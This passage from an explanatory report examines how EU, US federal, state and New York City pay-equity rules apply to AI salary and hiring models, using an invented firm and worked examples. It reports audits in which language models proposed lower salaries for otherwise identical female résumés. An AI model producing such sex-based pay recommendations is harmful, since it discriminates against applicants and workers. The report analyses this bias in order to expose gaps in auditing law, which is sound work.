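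The firm could avoid the assessment by raising senior women's pay from 60 to 62 and junior women's from 40 to 43. Senior women would then earn 4.6 percent less than senior men, and junior women 4.4 percent less than junior men. Those gaps could still be unlawful, because the right to equal pay has no 5 percent allowance. The unequal promotion rates wouldn't trigger an assessment either, because pay is compared only within categories.

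The EU Pay Transparency Directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most governments missed the deadline of 7 June 2026 for adopting them. *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, a tracker by the compliance company Trusaic updated in November 2026, lists only Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta as having met it. The National Law Review's *EU Pay Transparency* (2026) reported in August that several other countries were close to adopting laws.

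Elsewhere, only part of the directive applies to employers, or none of it. Poland has had rules on recruitment and salary disclosure since December 2025, but DCI Consulting's *The Transposition Deadline Has Passed And Most Member States Missed It* described full implementation as unlikely before early 2027. Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker*, updated on 20 November 2026, reports that Austria's only rules apply to the public services of five federal states, so no private employer there is covered.

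A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private employer when a country has missed the deadline for putting it into national law. But Littler, an employment law firm, warns that courts may interpret existing national law in line with the directive, and that employers may lose the grace period that a law passed on time would have given them. Workers also have a right to equal pay independent of the directive, under Article 157 of the EU's founding treaty, and have been able to enforce it against private employers since a 1976 court ruling.

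### Why the 5 percent threshold does not fit a model

The directive's 5 percent figure applies to the average pay of people who already work for an employer, not to the salaries a model proposes. Someone auditing a salary model may still be tempted to borrow it, because few other laws give a number.

Suppose the invented firm equalizes pay for its present staff, then adopts a tool that offers women 10 percent less than men in the same grade. If the firm replaces a tenth of its staff each year, the pay gap within each grade grows by about one point a year. That gap takes five years to reach 5 percent, although the tool's offers are unequal from the first day. Conversely, a firm with a fair new model may still have a large gap left over from old salaries.

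The 5 percent threshold is also too lenient for matched profiles. In a payroll, a small gap within a category may come from differences in experience or performance, which is one reason to allow some gap before requiring a full assessment. Matched profiles don't have those differences. Most of the gaps in the language-model audits were between 1 and 3 percent and would pass the test, but an employer who paid a woman 3 percent less because of her first name would be discriminating.

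### Federal law in the United States

The Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for men and women who do substantially equal work in the same establishment. A worker doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer can defend a pay difference that comes from seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of work, or another factor other than sex. A senior woman at the invented firm who earns 60 and works alongside a man earning 65 would have a strong claim unless something like the professional certificates explained the difference.

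The Act also forbids employers to comply by cutting anyone's pay. This limits how the firm can use its corrected model, which outputs a salary of 62.5 for all senior staff. The firm couldn't cut the senior men's pay from 65 to 62.5, so to equalise pay among its present staff it would have to raise the senior women's pay by 5, to 65.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hiring and promotion as well as pay, and it prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Since 1991 it has also barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by sex on employment-related tests. An American employer that corrected a hiring model by setting separate thresholds for men and women would therefore risk violating Title VII, even if the correction was meant to comply with it.

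Neither law requires an audit or sets a limit on the pay gap. Federal agencies adopted the best-known threshold in American discrimination law, the four-fifths rule, in 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate is treated as evidence of adverse impact. The rule was written for selection and makes little sense when applied to pay. The invented firm would pass even though women there earn, on average, 81 percent of what men earn.

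In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact by the end of September.

The change matters most for models without a gender column. If such a model subtracts 2.20 for a career break, the legal question is usually one of disparate impact. The executive order didn't affect disparate treatment, such as offering a woman less because a field reads "female". Workers can still sue over the career-break rule because an executive order can't repeal a statute, but without an agency investigation, an applicant may never learn that the rule exists.

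### State rules

Some states have their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on hiring, promotion or the terms of employment, including pay. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep related records for four years. They also make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims.

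Neither state requires a routine audit, but in California a good one may help an employer in court. California also requires private employers with 100 or more employees to report pay each year by sex, race, ethnicity and job category. Like the European reports, these figures show what people earn, not what a model recommends.

### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit uses records of how the tool has treated real candidates or, if there are too few, test data. It doesn't examine the tool's training data.

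The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

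Suppose a tool assesses 500 women and 500 men, picks 100 of each for interview and proposes a salary for everyone it picks.

| | Women | Men | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Average proposed salary | $92,000 | $100,000 | 0.92 |

The impact ratio is 1.00. If the women and men the tool selected are equally qualified and applied for the same jobs, it still offers the women $8,000 less, and the required audit would not show this.

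Applying the scoring version of the ratio to proposed salaries wouldn't solve the problem, because the ratio depends only on the shares of men and women above the median, not on how much each person would earn. At the invented firm, the model with seniority and gender predicts pay above the median for 60 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.5. Removing the direct penalty leaves the ratio at 0.5 because the same people remain above the median. Even the correction that makes men's and women's average predictions equal doesn't change the ratio.

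The breakdown by race and sex that New York requires wouldn't reveal a pay gap unless the auditor also compared salaries. Keita and colleagues found only a slight tendency to recommend more managerial jobs for the male versions of their résumés, but the male versions received higher average salary estimates within every ethnic group tested.

Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that carry heavy weight in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, so the published results may look better than those of a typical tool.

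The city has done little to check those judgements. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.
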